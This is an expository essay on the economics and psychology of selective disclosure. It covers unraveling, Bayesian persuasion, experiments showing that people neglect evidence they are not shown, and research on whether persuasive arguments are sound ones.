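This simplifies to x² + 2x − 1 = 0, so x = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. In 1,000 sales, about 293 sellers show their proof, 207 hide it and 500 have none. Unraveling starts as before, since sellers with good proof show it and lower the average of those who remain. It stops because the 500 sellers without proof can't do the same, which keeps the average from falling to zero. Sellers who hide their proof have products worth about 0.21 on average, but the buyer estimates 0.41. She makes the same estimate for sellers with no proof, whose products are worth 0.50 on average, so on average they are undervalued even though they hid nothing.

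The estimate depends on how likely the buyer thinks it is that the seller has proof:

| Chance that the seller has proof | Buyer's estimate after silence | Share of silent sellers who really have no proof |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 95% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% |

Even when 99% of sellers have proof, about one in eleven of those who have it can safely hide it. The table also illustrates a general result from Rappoport's *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (2025), that a receiver who expects the sender to have more evidence responds less favourably to whatever he shows her. This holds for any number of kinds of evidence and any receiver preferences, at least in the equilibrium that is best for her. Rappoport cites a finding by Shelton, Kim and Barak that jurors who knew more about forensics were less likely to convict on the same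 evidence, so a prosecutor who has no DNA evidence would prefer jurors who don't expect any.

The freedom to withhold evidence can also affect what people choose to do. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Disclosure and Choice*, describe an agent, such as a manager, who can choose a project that will certainly yield 4 or a gamble that yields 0 or 6 with equal probability. Investors can't see which he chose, and he cares only about what they think the outcome is. He may or may not get early proof of it. If the investors expected the safe project, they would take silence to mean 4. The manager could then secretly gamble, reveal a 6 and keep quiet about a 0, so the investors can't sensibly expect the safe project. If he gets proof no more than half the time, the only equilibrium is for him to gamble, and because the investors know this, they value the project at 3 on average. The manager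 would be better off with no control over what they saw.

### Other ways for silence to survive

Disclosure may cost a company money, either because it has to pay for an audit or because it tells competitors something useful. Suppose that on the scale from 1 to 5, proving quality costs the seller the equivalent of 0.6 points. Sellers with a 5, a 4 and a 3 still find it worthwhile, in that order. The buyer then values a silent seller's product at 1.5, and a seller with a 2 would get only 1.4 after paying for the proof. He therefore stays silent, and the buyer can't tell him apart from a seller with a 1. Robert Verrecchia analysed costs of this kind in 1983.

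The receiver may also be naive. Suppose 60% of buyers always assume that an undescribed product is a 3, while the others reason correctly, and the seller cares about the average estimate. If sellers with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, the careful buyers estimate 1.5 and the average over all buyers is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 2.4, so a seller with a 2 does better by staying silent than by being honest. The careful buyers are also worse off, because they can no longer tell a 2 from a 1. Finding out how many real buyers are naive in this way would take experiments.

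Unraveling can also fail if the receiver doesn't know which way the sender would like to mislead her. Rappoport credits Seidmann and Winter (1997) with the case where the direction depends on what the sender is hiding. Suppose job applicants have between 1 and 5 units of experience. Those with 1 or 2 would like to seem more experienced, and those with 4 or 5 are afraid of looking overqualified. If nobody says anything, the employer assumes 3, so nobody has a reason to speak. Scepticism doesn't help the employer, because she doesn't know whether a silent applicant is hiding too little experience or too much.

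Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to hear only a few of the salesman's facts. In one equilibrium, he presents his most favourable facts and she assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he showed. Gwern's example of the advocate with ten arguments uses the same inference. Milgrom showed that this inference can arise from both sides' incentives, at least if the facts are independent and the buyer knows how many there are.

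### Trimming a large set of data

In Dye's model the sender has one piece of evidence or none, but a drug company might have results from thousands of patients and leave out any number of them. Gao (2023) studied senders like this in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, assuming that the receiver can check that the data are real but not that they are complete, and doesn't know how much data the sender started with.

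Leaving out results makes the data set smaller, which the receiver can see. Suppose that a good drug works for 75% of patients, a poor one works for 50%, and trials match these rates exactly. A company with a poor drug and 1,000 patients has 500 successes and 500 failures. If it drops 333 failures, it is left with 500 successes and 167 failures, a success rate of 75%. It now looks like an honest company with a good drug and 667 patients. It can't pass for a company with a good drug and 1,000 patients, because that would take 750 successes.

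If the drug is as likely to be good as poor, and the company is as likely to have 667 patients as 1,000, a regulator who sees 500 successes and 167 failures should still give the drug a 50% chance of being good, because half the companies that submit such data are honest and the others have dropped some of their failures. A company with a good drug and 1,000 patients can convince the regulator completely, because no company with a poor drug can match its results.

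Gao shows that, in general, compared with the receiver seeing everything, selective disclosure benefits senders who have a lot of data and an unfavourable truth and hurts those with a favourable truth or little data. The senders it hurts honestly report all their data but still face suspicion. As the receiver's uncertainty about the amount of data disappears, the outcome approaches full information. In the example, a regulator who knew that the company had treated 1,000 patients would notice that 333 were missing.

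Unlike the policy makers in the tobacco model, Gao's receiver allows for the sender's motives. She is right on average, but she can't always tell a small study reported in full from a large one with some data left out.

### When a second speaker helps

Competition between interested speakers does not always bring out the truth. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied senders with verifiable information and found that the outcome depends on the receiver and on how far the senders' interests conflict.

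If the receiver thinks strategically, knows which facts matter and understands what the sender wants, competition between senders may be unnecessary. The buyer in the 1-to-5 example learns the truth from a single seller because she treats anything he leaves out as bad news.

If the buyer is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition between sellers isn't generally enough to reveal the truth. Suppose she always takes silence to mean a rating of 3, and two sellers offer the same product, which is really a 1. Both want her to rate it highly, so neither will tell her. Similarly, two rival salesmen of gas furnaces may each point out the flaws in the other's model, but neither will mention a cost that all gas furnaces share. A buyer who has never heard of this cost won't notice the omission.

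A second speaker helps much more if his interests are sufficiently opposed to the first one's. Suppose the naive buyer also hears from someone who wants her to rate the product as low as possible. The seller will prove a 4 or a 5, and his opponent will prove a 1 or a 2. If neither speaks, the product is a 3, which is what she assumes anyway. She is right every time without knowing what either speaker wants or thinking about what silence means. This illustrates Milgrom and Roberts's point that competition can reduce or even eliminate the receiver's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication. In a later paper on competition, the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica describe the condition more generally, requiring that in each state of the world some sender wants that state known.

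The same thing can happen if the receiver is trying to advance the senders' welfare. Suppose a mediator wants to divide an estate to do the most good for the heirs as a group. If she is about to choose a worse division because she doesn't know some fact, at least one heir would do better under the best one, so he has a reason to tell her the fact.

Milgrom and Roberts conclude that in other settings good decisions require both competition and sophisticated scepticism. Vaccari (2023) describes the result as applying when the senders are well informed and have too much to lose by misreporting. If the seller's opponent had proof only half the time, the naive buyer would mistake half of the 1s and 2s for 3s. At the diamond auction, if both owners hired arguers and each found all ten signs in his favour, a buyer who took every sign at face value would be back at even odds. If the arguer for box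 A found only seven of his ten, she would give odds of 8 to 1 for box B. Economists have since built many models of competing advocates whose speakers differ in skill, knowledge or honesty.

### Choosing what to investigate

All the senders described so far already have their evidence and choose what to show. A sender can also choose what evidence to look for, and this can benefit him even if he must report the result honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate this with a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. The prosecutor and the judge both think there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she will convict if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor benefits equally from just and unjust convictions. He decides whom to subpoena, which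 forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witness, but the law requires him to report the full outcome.

If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge always acquits. If his investigation reveals the truth in every case, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. But he can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation, one that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates 3 out of every 7 innocent defendants.

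Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. The judge knows this, so when she sees an incriminating result she puts the probability of guilt at 50%, which is just enough to convict. She convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

The highest false-alarm rate the prosecutor can use is 3/7. If f is the fraction of innocent defendants whom the investigation incriminates, the probability of guilt after an incriminating result is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7f), which falls below 0.5 if f is more than 3/7. The prosecutor also has no reason to let the investigation clear guilty defendants, since that would only lose him convictions.

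The judge's beliefs follow the conservation of expected evidence. She ends up 50% confident of guilt in 60% of cases and 0% confident in the rest, which averages to the 30% she started with. The prosecutor can't change this average, but he can change how her beliefs are spread around it. This helps him because she switches from acquitting to convicting at 50%. Incriminating results bring her exactly to that point, and he loses nothing by convincing her that the other defendants are innocent, since she would have acquitted them anyway. If he were paid in proportion to her confidence in guilt, no investigation would make him better off on average.

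The judge gains nothing from the investigation. She would be right 70% of the time if she acquitted everyone without it, and she is still right 70% of the time with it, because she wrongly convicts 30 of the 100 defendants. If she could bind herself in advance to convict only when guilt was at least 90% likely, the prosecutor's best investigation would incriminate only 1 in 21 innocent defendants, and she would be right about 97% of the time. But without a way to bind herself, the prosecutor wouldn't believe she would keep to that standard, because she would do better by convicting a defendant who was, say, 60% likely to be guilty.

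Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't hide or distort the result once he has it, so their prosecutor, unlike the clever arguer, doesn't filter evidence. He resembles the propagandist who ran 1,000 trials of one patient each, except that he publishes every result and could truthfully tell a listener that he had left nothing out.

### Investigations behind the scenes

A sender who reports one study in full may have run others. Drug companies must report the trials they register in advance, but after a drug is approved they can run more and illegally withhold bad results. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, cite an estimate that only about 41% of 4,209 trials legally required to have their results reported met the one-year deadline. In their model, the sender publicly commits to one experiment and reports its result, and can then run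 more experiments in private and show only the results he likes.

They found that the sender can't do as well as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model if the receiver is sufficiently uncertain about how many extra experiments he can run, and if he would gain from selective disclosure after the public experiment that would otherwise be best for him. Otherwise, hidden experiments need not leave him worse off. For instance, if the receiver knows that he can run exactly five extra experiments, he can run five uninformative ones and show her all the results, which proves that he has hidden nothing.

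In the paper's example, the receiver takes one of three actions, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. Suppose these are the numbers of units a customer orders from a seller. She orders none if she puts the chance that the product is good below 1/3, two if she puts it between 1/3 and 2/3, and three if she puts it higher. Her initial estimate is 1/4. If the seller could not run private tests, his best public test would move her estimate to either 0 or 1/3, and at 1/3 she would order two units. But if he can run them, he would then be tempted to run a decisive test in private and reveal the result only if it was good, so as to sell three. If the customer thinks he may have done this and hears nothing more, her estimate drops below 1/3 and she orders nothing.

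The prosecutor doesn't have this problem. After an incriminating result, the judge already convicts, so he has nothing to gain from another test. After an exonerating result, she is certain the defendant is innocent, so no further test could change her mind.

Escudé (2026), in *Covert learning and disclosure*, considers a sender whose whole investigation is secret and who can prove only some of what he finds. Suppose a claim starts out 25% likely, and he can prove only that his findings make it at least 50% likely. The receiver can't see how hard he looked. If she took his proof to mean 80%, he could do a less demanding investigation that reached 50% more often and present the same proof. So she takes it to mean exactly 50%, and he has no reason to look for anything stronger. She learns everything he found, but he chose an investigation that doesn't reveal much. If he can also prove that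 the claim is at least 90% likely, then in Escudé's example he looks for evidence that strong, and both of them are better off. The receiver does best if the sender can prove a claim only when he is certain of it, because he then investigates until he knows the truth.

### When the sender can say anything

All these results depend on the sender being unable to lie, or at least to lie freely. Economists call messages "cheap talk" if they are free to send and the receiver can't check them. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a sender whose interests partly conflict with the receiver's will, in effect, report only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Suppose an adviser knows the right size for a budget, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and wants the receiver to spend 0.1 more than that. She can't rely on an exact figure,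 because he would exaggerate it. But he can credibly say whether the right size is above or below 0.3. If he says "below", she spends 0.15, and if he says "above", she spends 0.65. When the right size is exactly 0.3, he would like her to spend 0.4, which is halfway between those amounts, so he is indifferent between the two messages. On either side of 0.3, he prefers to tell the truth. With a smaller conflict of interest, he could report in finer ranges. The seller who always wants the buyer's estimate to be as high as possible can't credibly report even a range. Every seller would use whatever words produced the highest estimate, so the buyer would learn nothing from them.

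## Do people allow for evidence they are not shown?

Selection neglect means treating the evidence one sees as if it were a fair sample. A buyer who does this takes the blue stamp at face value and concludes nothing from the signs the arguer never mentions. Disclosure theory depends on how common this is, because a seller proves the quality of his product to keep buyers from thinking worse of it. Economists have mostly studied the question with number games, in which they can calculate what a careful listener would conclude and compare it with what people say.

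### Numbers missing from the screen

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked people to estimate the average of six numbers drawn at random by a computer from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one of the six and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. If she guessed above 100, the computer showed her every other number above 100, and added lower ones only if there were fewer than three. If she guessed below 100, it applied the same rule to numbers below 100. Participants knew how the numbers were selected and couldn't start until they had answered questions about it correctly. They could earn up to €18 for an accurate estimate.

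In one task, the numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 90 and 50. If a participant saw the first 150 and guessed high, she was then shown the next three numbers, but not the 90 or the 50. The four numbers she had seen averaged 130, but she knew that two were missing and that both were below 100. A number below 100 could be 50, 70 or 90, so her best guess for each missing number was 70, and her best estimate of the average was (520 + 140)/6 = 110.

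A control group saw the same numbers, plus a 70 or a 130 in place of each hidden one. Their average estimate in this task was 109.8. The other participants' average estimate was 119.4, about halfway between the right answer and the average of the visible numbers. Over all eight tasks, these participants averaged 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the correct estimate and 1 is the plain average of the visible numbers.

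But few of them consistently went halfway. Enke found the point on this scale that best fitted each person's answers. It was either 0 or 1 for 60% of the people who faced the filter. Many of the others were inconsistent from task to task. Of the 53% who answered fairly consistently, 87% either corrected exactly for the hidden numbers or ignored them.

### What made people correct

Participants might not have thought of the hidden numbers, or they might have thought of them but not known how to allow for them. The calculation doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, because almost 80% answered correctly when Enke asked directly what numbers above 100, or below 100, would average.

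He then removed the selection problem by showing each participant four numbers picked at random from the eight the computer drew. The visible numbers were now a fair sample, but the four hidden ones still counted toward the average, and the best guess for each was 100. If the visible numbers averaged 120, the best estimate for all eight was 110. People ignored the hidden numbers about as often as before, which suggests many of them had never thought about what was missing.

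When the instructions and the screen included a hint to pay attention to the numbers the computer didn't show, average neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.30 and median neglect from 0.50 to 0.10.

Simpler arithmetic also reduced neglect. In one version, every number above 100 was a 130, and in another the high numbers were 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 and 150. Every low number was a 70 in both versions, so a participant who had guessed high only had to remember that some 70s were missing. Neglect was 0.2 to 0.3 lower with the simple numbers. It fell by a similar amount when participants had to average only two of the awkward numbers. Enke's explanation is that people who are busy adding up what they see have less attention left for what they don't see.

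One group in this experiment did six practice tasks and learned the right answer after each, but still neglected the hidden numbers as much as everyone else. A participant who said 110 and learns that the average was 97 knows she was wrong, but she may blame an unlucky draw.

Participants with better school grades and those who took longer neglected the hidden numbers somewhat less. But the relationship with time was weak. Taken literally, it implies that a person who ignored the hidden numbers would need about four more minutes per task to account for them fully. The average time was 48 seconds. So carelessness probably doesn't explain much of the difference between people.

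### What people make of silence

In Enke's experiment, a computer filtered the evidence and no one gained from the filtering. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) used human senders who could gain by misleading. The game is nearly the same as the example of the seller whose product rates from 1 to 5. The sender sees a secret number and either reports it truthfully or says nothing. The receiver then guesses the number, and she earns more the closer her guess is, while the sender earns more the higher it is. If unraveling were complete, only senders with a 1 would stay silent.

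The 324 participants played 45 rounds each. Senders reported a 4 or a 5 more than 90% of the time and a 3 more than 80% of the time, but a 2 only 44.5% of the time and a 1 only 11% of the time. Unraveling began at the top, as the theory predicts, but stalled at 2.

The senders with a 2 had good reason to stay silent. In the groups without feedback, receivers who heard nothing guessed about 2.2 or 2.3 on average, while the unreported numbers actually averaged about 1.7 or 1.8. When asked, senders in these groups predicted the receivers' average guess quite accurately. Receivers were much less accurate about senders, who reported 2s and 3s more often than receivers thought. This led receivers to overestimate the unreported numbers.

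Some participants kept one role throughout, and others swapped roles at random. Receivers who had been senders, and had presumably withheld their own low numbers, were no more suspicious than the rest when they got no feedback. Raising the stakes tenfold for one extra decision didn't significantly reduce receivers' losses either.

One group learned the secret number after every round, including the rounds in which the sender had said nothing. Their guesses improved a great deal:

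| Group | True average after silence, rounds 1–15 | Average guess, rounds 1–15 | True average after silence, rounds 31–45 | Average guess, rounds 31–45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 1.81 | 2.33 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
| No feedback, changing roles | 1.88 | 2.46 | 1.67 | 2.09 |
| Feedback, changing roles | 1.90 | 2.19 | 1.46 | 1.50 |

Feedback is easier to learn from in this game than in Enke's. A receiver who guesses 2.5 after a silence and keeps finding that the number was a 1 can guess lower next time, even if she never works out why.

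Statistics about senders in general were much less useful. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues told the participants whose roles changed how often senders had reported and withheld each number. From this, participants could calculate the average withheld number. Over the next five rounds, their guesses about withheld numbers didn't change significantly, and if anything they rose.

The senders behaved roughly as in the earlier example with 60% naive buyers, where sellers with a 2 stay silent and those with a 3 speak. Jin and colleagues estimated how much weight receivers gave, after a silence, to the naive belief that all five numbers were equally likely. With fixed roles and no feedback, that weight was somewhere between 4% and 59%, too wide a range to say much about the average. Most estimates for individuals were close to one extreme or the other, as in Enke's experiment.

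### Learning from other people's choices

Other people's decisions often filter the evidence we see. For example, we can ask parents how happy they are with children, but we can't observe how happy people who chose not to have children would have been as parents. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023) reproduced this situation with an investment game in *Everyday econometricians*.

A project succeeds if three ten-sided dice add up to at least 22. Each investor sees only one die. In the later rounds she can pay €1 for a project that returns €3.40 if it succeeds, so it is worth investing if the chance of success is above about 29%. The chance is 28% if her die shows an 8 and 36% if it shows a 9, so she should invest only on a 9 or a 10.

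She also had a record of how earlier projects turned out for two other people, each of whom saw a different die. The record included only projects that they had chosen to invest in. Suppose her die shows a 6. The other two must then add up to at least 16, which happens in 15 of the 100 possible combinations, so her true chance is 15%. Suppose also that the other two people each invest whenever their own die shows a 6 or more. This keeps half of each person's projects out of the record, but none of the successful ones, because two dice can't add up to 16 if one of them shows 5 or less. So 15 out of every 50 projects in the record succeeded, or 30%. If she trusts the record, she will invest when her die shows a 6. The others will then see a record distorted by her decisions, so the mistake can persist.

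The experiment had 192 participants, split equally among four groups. All of them knew how the dice determined success, so they could have ignored the record. In the last five rounds, a control group that also saw the outcomes of rejected projects was willing to invest on 28% of the possible die values. The group with the filtered record was willing to invest on 36%. A careful investor would choose 20%, and one who trusted the filtered record would choose 50%. The control group also invested too often, so only the 8-point difference is evidence of selection neglect, much less than the 30 points expected under full neglect.

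In the third group, a computer that could see all three dice replaced one of the three members and invested only in projects that would succeed. Participants knew this, but they invested on 42% of values. A well-informed investor makes the record more misleading for people who trust it, because the failing projects she avoids never appear in it.

In the last group, all three people saw the same die. They invested about as often as the control group, although their record was filtered too. If the others see the same 6 that a participant sees, they decide whether to invest knowing nothing about the other two dice. Any projects with a 6 that get into the record are therefore a fair sample of such projects. A filter does no harm if it selects only on something the listener already takes into account.

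Barron and colleagues also ran an online experiment in which each participant made one decision, using the record of an earlier group. They classified the vast majority of participants as at least partly naive. Simplifying the relationship between the signs and success reduced the neglect, but a substantial amount remained.

### When people know only that there is a filter

Participants in Enke's experiment knew exactly how the computer chose what to show them. *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022) varied how much people knew about the filter. Each participant had a virtual urn of 100 red and blue balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red, with equal probability. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls with replacement and showed the participant every red ball but only one in ten of the blue balls. After each round, participants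 guessed how many red balls were in their urn and said how confident they were.

One group of 62 people knew the rule the computer used to pick which of the five draws to show. A second group knew that it showed only some of the draws, but not how it picked them. A third group heard nothing about hidden draws. All three possible answers were equally likely, so a group that guessed well would have said "60" about a third of the time. The first group did so 31% of the time, the second 53% and the third 57%. Telling people only that some draws were hidden therefore made very little difference.

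The second and third groups also had good reason to suspect that their samples were biased. With 40 red balls in the urn, 50 draws will produce about 20 red balls and 30 blue ones, and the participant will see the red balls but only about three of the blue. Even with 60 red balls in the urn, the most that participants knew was possible, a fair sample of 23 would include 20 or more red balls only about once in 200 times. Yet as the rounds went on, people in these groups guessed "60" more often and became more confident, ending up about as confident as the people who knew the rule.

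López-Pérez and colleagues argue that people treat the sample as fair when they don't know the rule because they have no other simple way to proceed. Training in statistics did not affect how much participants overestimated. In the two groups that didn't know the rule, more reflective participants were more likely to overestimate, because they applied the assumption of a fair sample more consistently.

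People who knew the rule in this experiment corrected for it, whereas many of Enke's participants didn't. One likely reason is that the correction was easier here. A participant who saw two red balls and knew that the computer always showed red balls could subtract two from five and conclude that the other three were blue. López-Pérez and colleagues suspect that even people who know the rule will treat the sample as fair if the problem is complicated enough.

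### From numbers to arguments

Together, the experiments suggest that people allow for missing evidence when they know the reporting rule, the correction is simple, and something reminds them that evidence is missing. Repeated feedback also helps if it shows them directly what silence usually means.

Someone listening to an argument rarely has these advantages. She may know which side the speaker is on, but she usually doesn't know how long he looked for arguments or what he left out. That puts her closer to the second group in the urn experiment than to the first. Even if she remembers that arguments are missing, she has no number like 70 to fill in for them. She is also busy following the speaker, which, if Enke is right about attention, makes her less likely to think about what he hasn't said. On questions such as whether a policy will work, she may wait years to find out whether she was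 right, or never find out.

On the other hand, people have more experience with salesmen and politicians than with computers that hide numbers. The receivers in the disclosure game got no hints, but they still treated silence as bad news. Without feedback and with fixed roles, they lowered their guesses from 3, the average of all five numbers, to 2.24, about 60% of the way to the right answer. A listener may do even better if she has already heard the other side's best arguments, since she knows some of what the speaker left out.

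None of these four experiments used arguments, so they can't settle how the two effects balance. Some evidence comes from less artificial settings. Enke lists *On the Evaluation of One-Sided Evidence* (1996), by the psychologists Lyle Brenner, Derek Koehler and Amos Tversky, among the applications of a theory that people treat the sample they see as unbiased. In 2009, Jonathan Koehler and Molly Mercer studied mutual fund companies that advertise only their best-performing funds. Barron and colleagues report that both expert and novice investors failed to allow for this. Jin and colleagues cite a study of films that studios had withheld from critics before release, in which audiences didn't fully infer that these films tended to be worse. These cases suggest that experience of advertising isn't enough to make people correct fully. But judging whether an argument is sound takes more than reading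 a number such as a fund's past return.

### Disclosure to people who average what they see

If everyone neglected selection completely, unraveling would never start. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) analyses a receiver who averages whatever evidence she sees. In one example, the right answer is 5, and each piece of evidence points to 9 with probability 1/5 and to 4 with probability 4/5. We can think of the evidence as studies of a policy's effect. An advocate who wants a high estimate and has 100 studies will have about 20 nines and 80 fours. If he is the only speaker, he will show only the nines, and the receiver will conclude that the answer is 9. She doesn't hold the missing studies against him, so he has no reason to show them.

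An opposing advocate with 100 studies of his own will show only fours. This helps the receiver, but how much it helps depends on the attention each side's evidence gets. If each advocate has half of her attention and can fill it as he likes, she will weight the nines and the fours equally and conclude 6.5, even though fours are four times as common.

Cao and Sun propose giving each study its own slot in advance and leaving the slot empty if its owner withholds the study. The first advocate then fills 20 slots with nines, and the second fills 80 with fours. Both had the same opportunity to present evidence, but the second had more to present and so filled more slots. The average of what the receiver sees is (20 × 9 + 80 × 4)/100 = 5, which is the right answer, and the receiver reaches it without thinking about what either advocate left out.

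The arrangement works if both advocates draw on the same kind of evidence and the panel that assigns the slots can stop them from moving unused space to better findings. If they draw on different kinds of evidence, the right way to divide the slots may depend on the truth, which the panel doesn't know. The receiver's estimate is also less precise than if both sides had shown everything. By Cao and Sun's formula, its variance in this example is 36% higher when there are many studies.

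Cao and Sun acknowledge that experiments such as those of Jin and colleagues show that people are too trusting, but not that they ignore selection completely. In this example, a careful receiver would also reach the right answer, because she would realise that the first advocate's 80 empty slots must stand for fours and the second's 20 for nines, and the average of all 200 studies is 5.

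## Are persuasive arguments usually good arguments?

Psychologists have studied how well people can tell sound arguments from unsound ones, mostly by giving them a message and then asking how much they agree with it. The results depend on who the listeners are, what they have at stake, and what the researchers count as a good argument, which is hard to settle.

### Measuring quality without asking the audience

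The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo defined a strong message as one that prompts mostly favourable thoughts in people told to think about it, and a weak message as one that prompts mostly unfavourable thoughts. They then reported that strong messages persuade attentive people better than weak ones do. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) quotes Daniel O'Keefe, who studies persuasion, comparing this to announcing that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried". If a strong message had failed to persuade attentive people, researchers would have concluded that it wasn't strong.

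To test whether persuasive arguments are good, a researcher needs a standard that doesn't depend on the audience's judgment. She can use a list of criteria, such as the logicians Anthony Blair and Ralph Johnson's, which ask whether the reasons given are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. Michael Hoffmann and Richard Catrambone have expanded these into eight tests for spotting bad arguments. She can also ask experts to rate the arguments, though experts have opinions about the conclusions too. Or she can use questions whose answers she knows, such as logic puzzles, and see whether people accept the arguments for the right answers. But few questions outside mathematics and logic have such clear answers, and a good argument can have a false conclusion. For example, the blue stamp is a good reason to choose box B, even though a third of the stamped boxes are empty.

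### The elaboration likelihood model

Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model describes two ways a message can change someone's mind. "Elaboration" means thinking about the issue. On the central route, the listener examines the arguments. On the peripheral route, she relies on simple cues, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert or whether other people agree with him. She is more likely to take the central route if the issue affects her personally or she enjoys thinking, and if she knows the subject and nothing distracts her. O'Keefe emphasises in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion* that the routes are two ends of a continuum. Most listeners therefore use some mixture of both.

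In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (1981), Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman tested the model on 145 students at the University of Missouri. Each student heard a recording arguing that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject. The researchers told half the students that the exam might start the following year, so they could expect to take it, and the rest that it might start in ten years. They attributed the recording either to a class at a local high school or to the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor.

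The recordings also differed in their arguments. The strong version contained eight arguments backed by data. One was that test scores had stopped falling at universities that had introduced the exam. The weak version was just as long and also had eight arguments, but one of them was that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

The table gives the students' average support for the exam, where 0 is the average for everyone and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Another 18 students, who heard no recording, averaged −0.18.

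| | Carnegie Commission | High-school class |
|---|---|---|
| Exam next year, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Exam next year, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| Exam in ten years, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Exam in ten years, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Among students who might have to take the exam, strong arguments raised support by about 1.1 standard deviations compared with weak ones, while the prestigious source raised it by only 0.1. Among the other students, strong arguments raised support by about 0.3 and the source by 0.7. These students were slightly more favourable after weak arguments from the Carnegie Commission than after strong ones from the high-school class, though that gap could be due to chance. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found a similar pattern with magazine advertisements, where sports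 celebrities had more influence on readers who had little interest in the product.

The strength of the arguments also affected how qualified the speaker seemed. Students rated his qualifications at 7.6 out of 11 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones, a bigger difference than the one produced by telling them who he was (6.8 against 5.7). Impressive arguments may therefore also gain an arguer the trust of listeners who go by credentials.

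Petty and colleagues used the same number of arguments in every recording because the number can itself persuade. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, describe a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo in which people who seemed to be relying on shortcuts agreed more with nine arguments than with three. They probably assumed that a longer case is a stronger one. Chaiken (1980) found instead that six arguments persuaded more involved participants better than two did, while less involved participants went by how likable the speaker was and ignored the number, perhaps because one shortcut was enough for them. Counting arguments can be reasonable, since there is usually more to say for a true claim than for a false one. But a clever arguer can nearly always think of another point, and even a weak one can persuade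 people who don't examine it.

### What attentive listeners overlook

Because Petty and Cacioppo had selected their arguments by people's reactions, the exam experiment can't show on its own that the attentive students preferred sound arguments. In *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments*, two judges, one a lecturer in argumentation, checked eighteen of the arguments by answering critical questions specific to each type of argument. If an argument explained why something happened, for instance, they asked whether there were other plausible explanations. About 3% of the answers were unfavourable for the strong arguments, compared with 25% for the weak ones. So the audiences had favoured the better arguments, at least when the difference was this large.

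It is less clear what the audiences had noticed. An argument for a policy usually claims that the policy will have some effect and that the effect is desirable. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* (Areni and Lutz, 1988) found that people who read Petty and Cacioppo's arguments judged the effects in the strong ones to be more desirable, but no more probable, than those in the weak ones. The effects in the strong arguments included higher starting salaries, while one weak argument cited an increase in student anxiety.

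The researchers who had checked the arguments then varied only how well the evidence supported the promised benefits. Sixty students at the University of Nijmegen read that a new oral exam had raised grades by 34%, improved teaching and led to higher starting salaries. In the flawed version, the university had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials over the same period, which might explain the better grades. The evidence for better teaching came from a teacher instead of the education ministry, and the evidence about salaries came from a single hotel and catering school.

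The flaws made no significant difference to the students' opinions, even among those who might have to take the exam. With only 15 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. But the students also wrote down their thoughts about the exam, and only 2 of the 302 thoughts mentioned any of the flaws, so hardly anyone seems to have noticed them. In *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken also varied the two components separately and found that texts were more persuasive when they promised more desirable effects.

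If this is typical, even attentive listeners mostly ask whether they would like a policy's result and forget to ask whether the policy would produce it. An advocate might then be more persuasive claiming a large benefit with poor evidence than a modest benefit with good evidence.

### Are people built to judge arguments?

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber are more optimistic. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), they propose that reasoning evolved mainly for arguing, that is, for finding arguments to persuade others and judging the arguments others offer. Most psychologists had assumed that it evolved to help individuals reach better beliefs and decisions on their own.

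Mercier and Sperber start from the observation that communication will last only if it benefits both speakers and listeners. If speakers could easily mislead listeners, listeners would stop paying attention. People therefore need what the two call epistemic vigilance. They adjust their trust according to how competent and well-meaning a speaker seems, and check what he says against what they already believe. A speaker they don't trust enough can still persuade them by starting from premises they accept and showing that rejecting his conclusion would be inconsistent.

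The theory predicts that people will be biased when they look for arguments and much better at judging other people's arguments. Some evidence supports both predictions. In studies by Deanna Kuhn and David Perkins, people asked to defend their opinions generally failed to anticipate objections. But when Kuhn and her colleagues presented mock jurors with a verdict other than their own, nearly all of them could argue against it. About 40% of people fail to draw the right conclusion from "if there is a vowel on the card, there is an even number" and "there is not an even number", but people easily follow reasoning of this form when they are evaluating what someone has told them.

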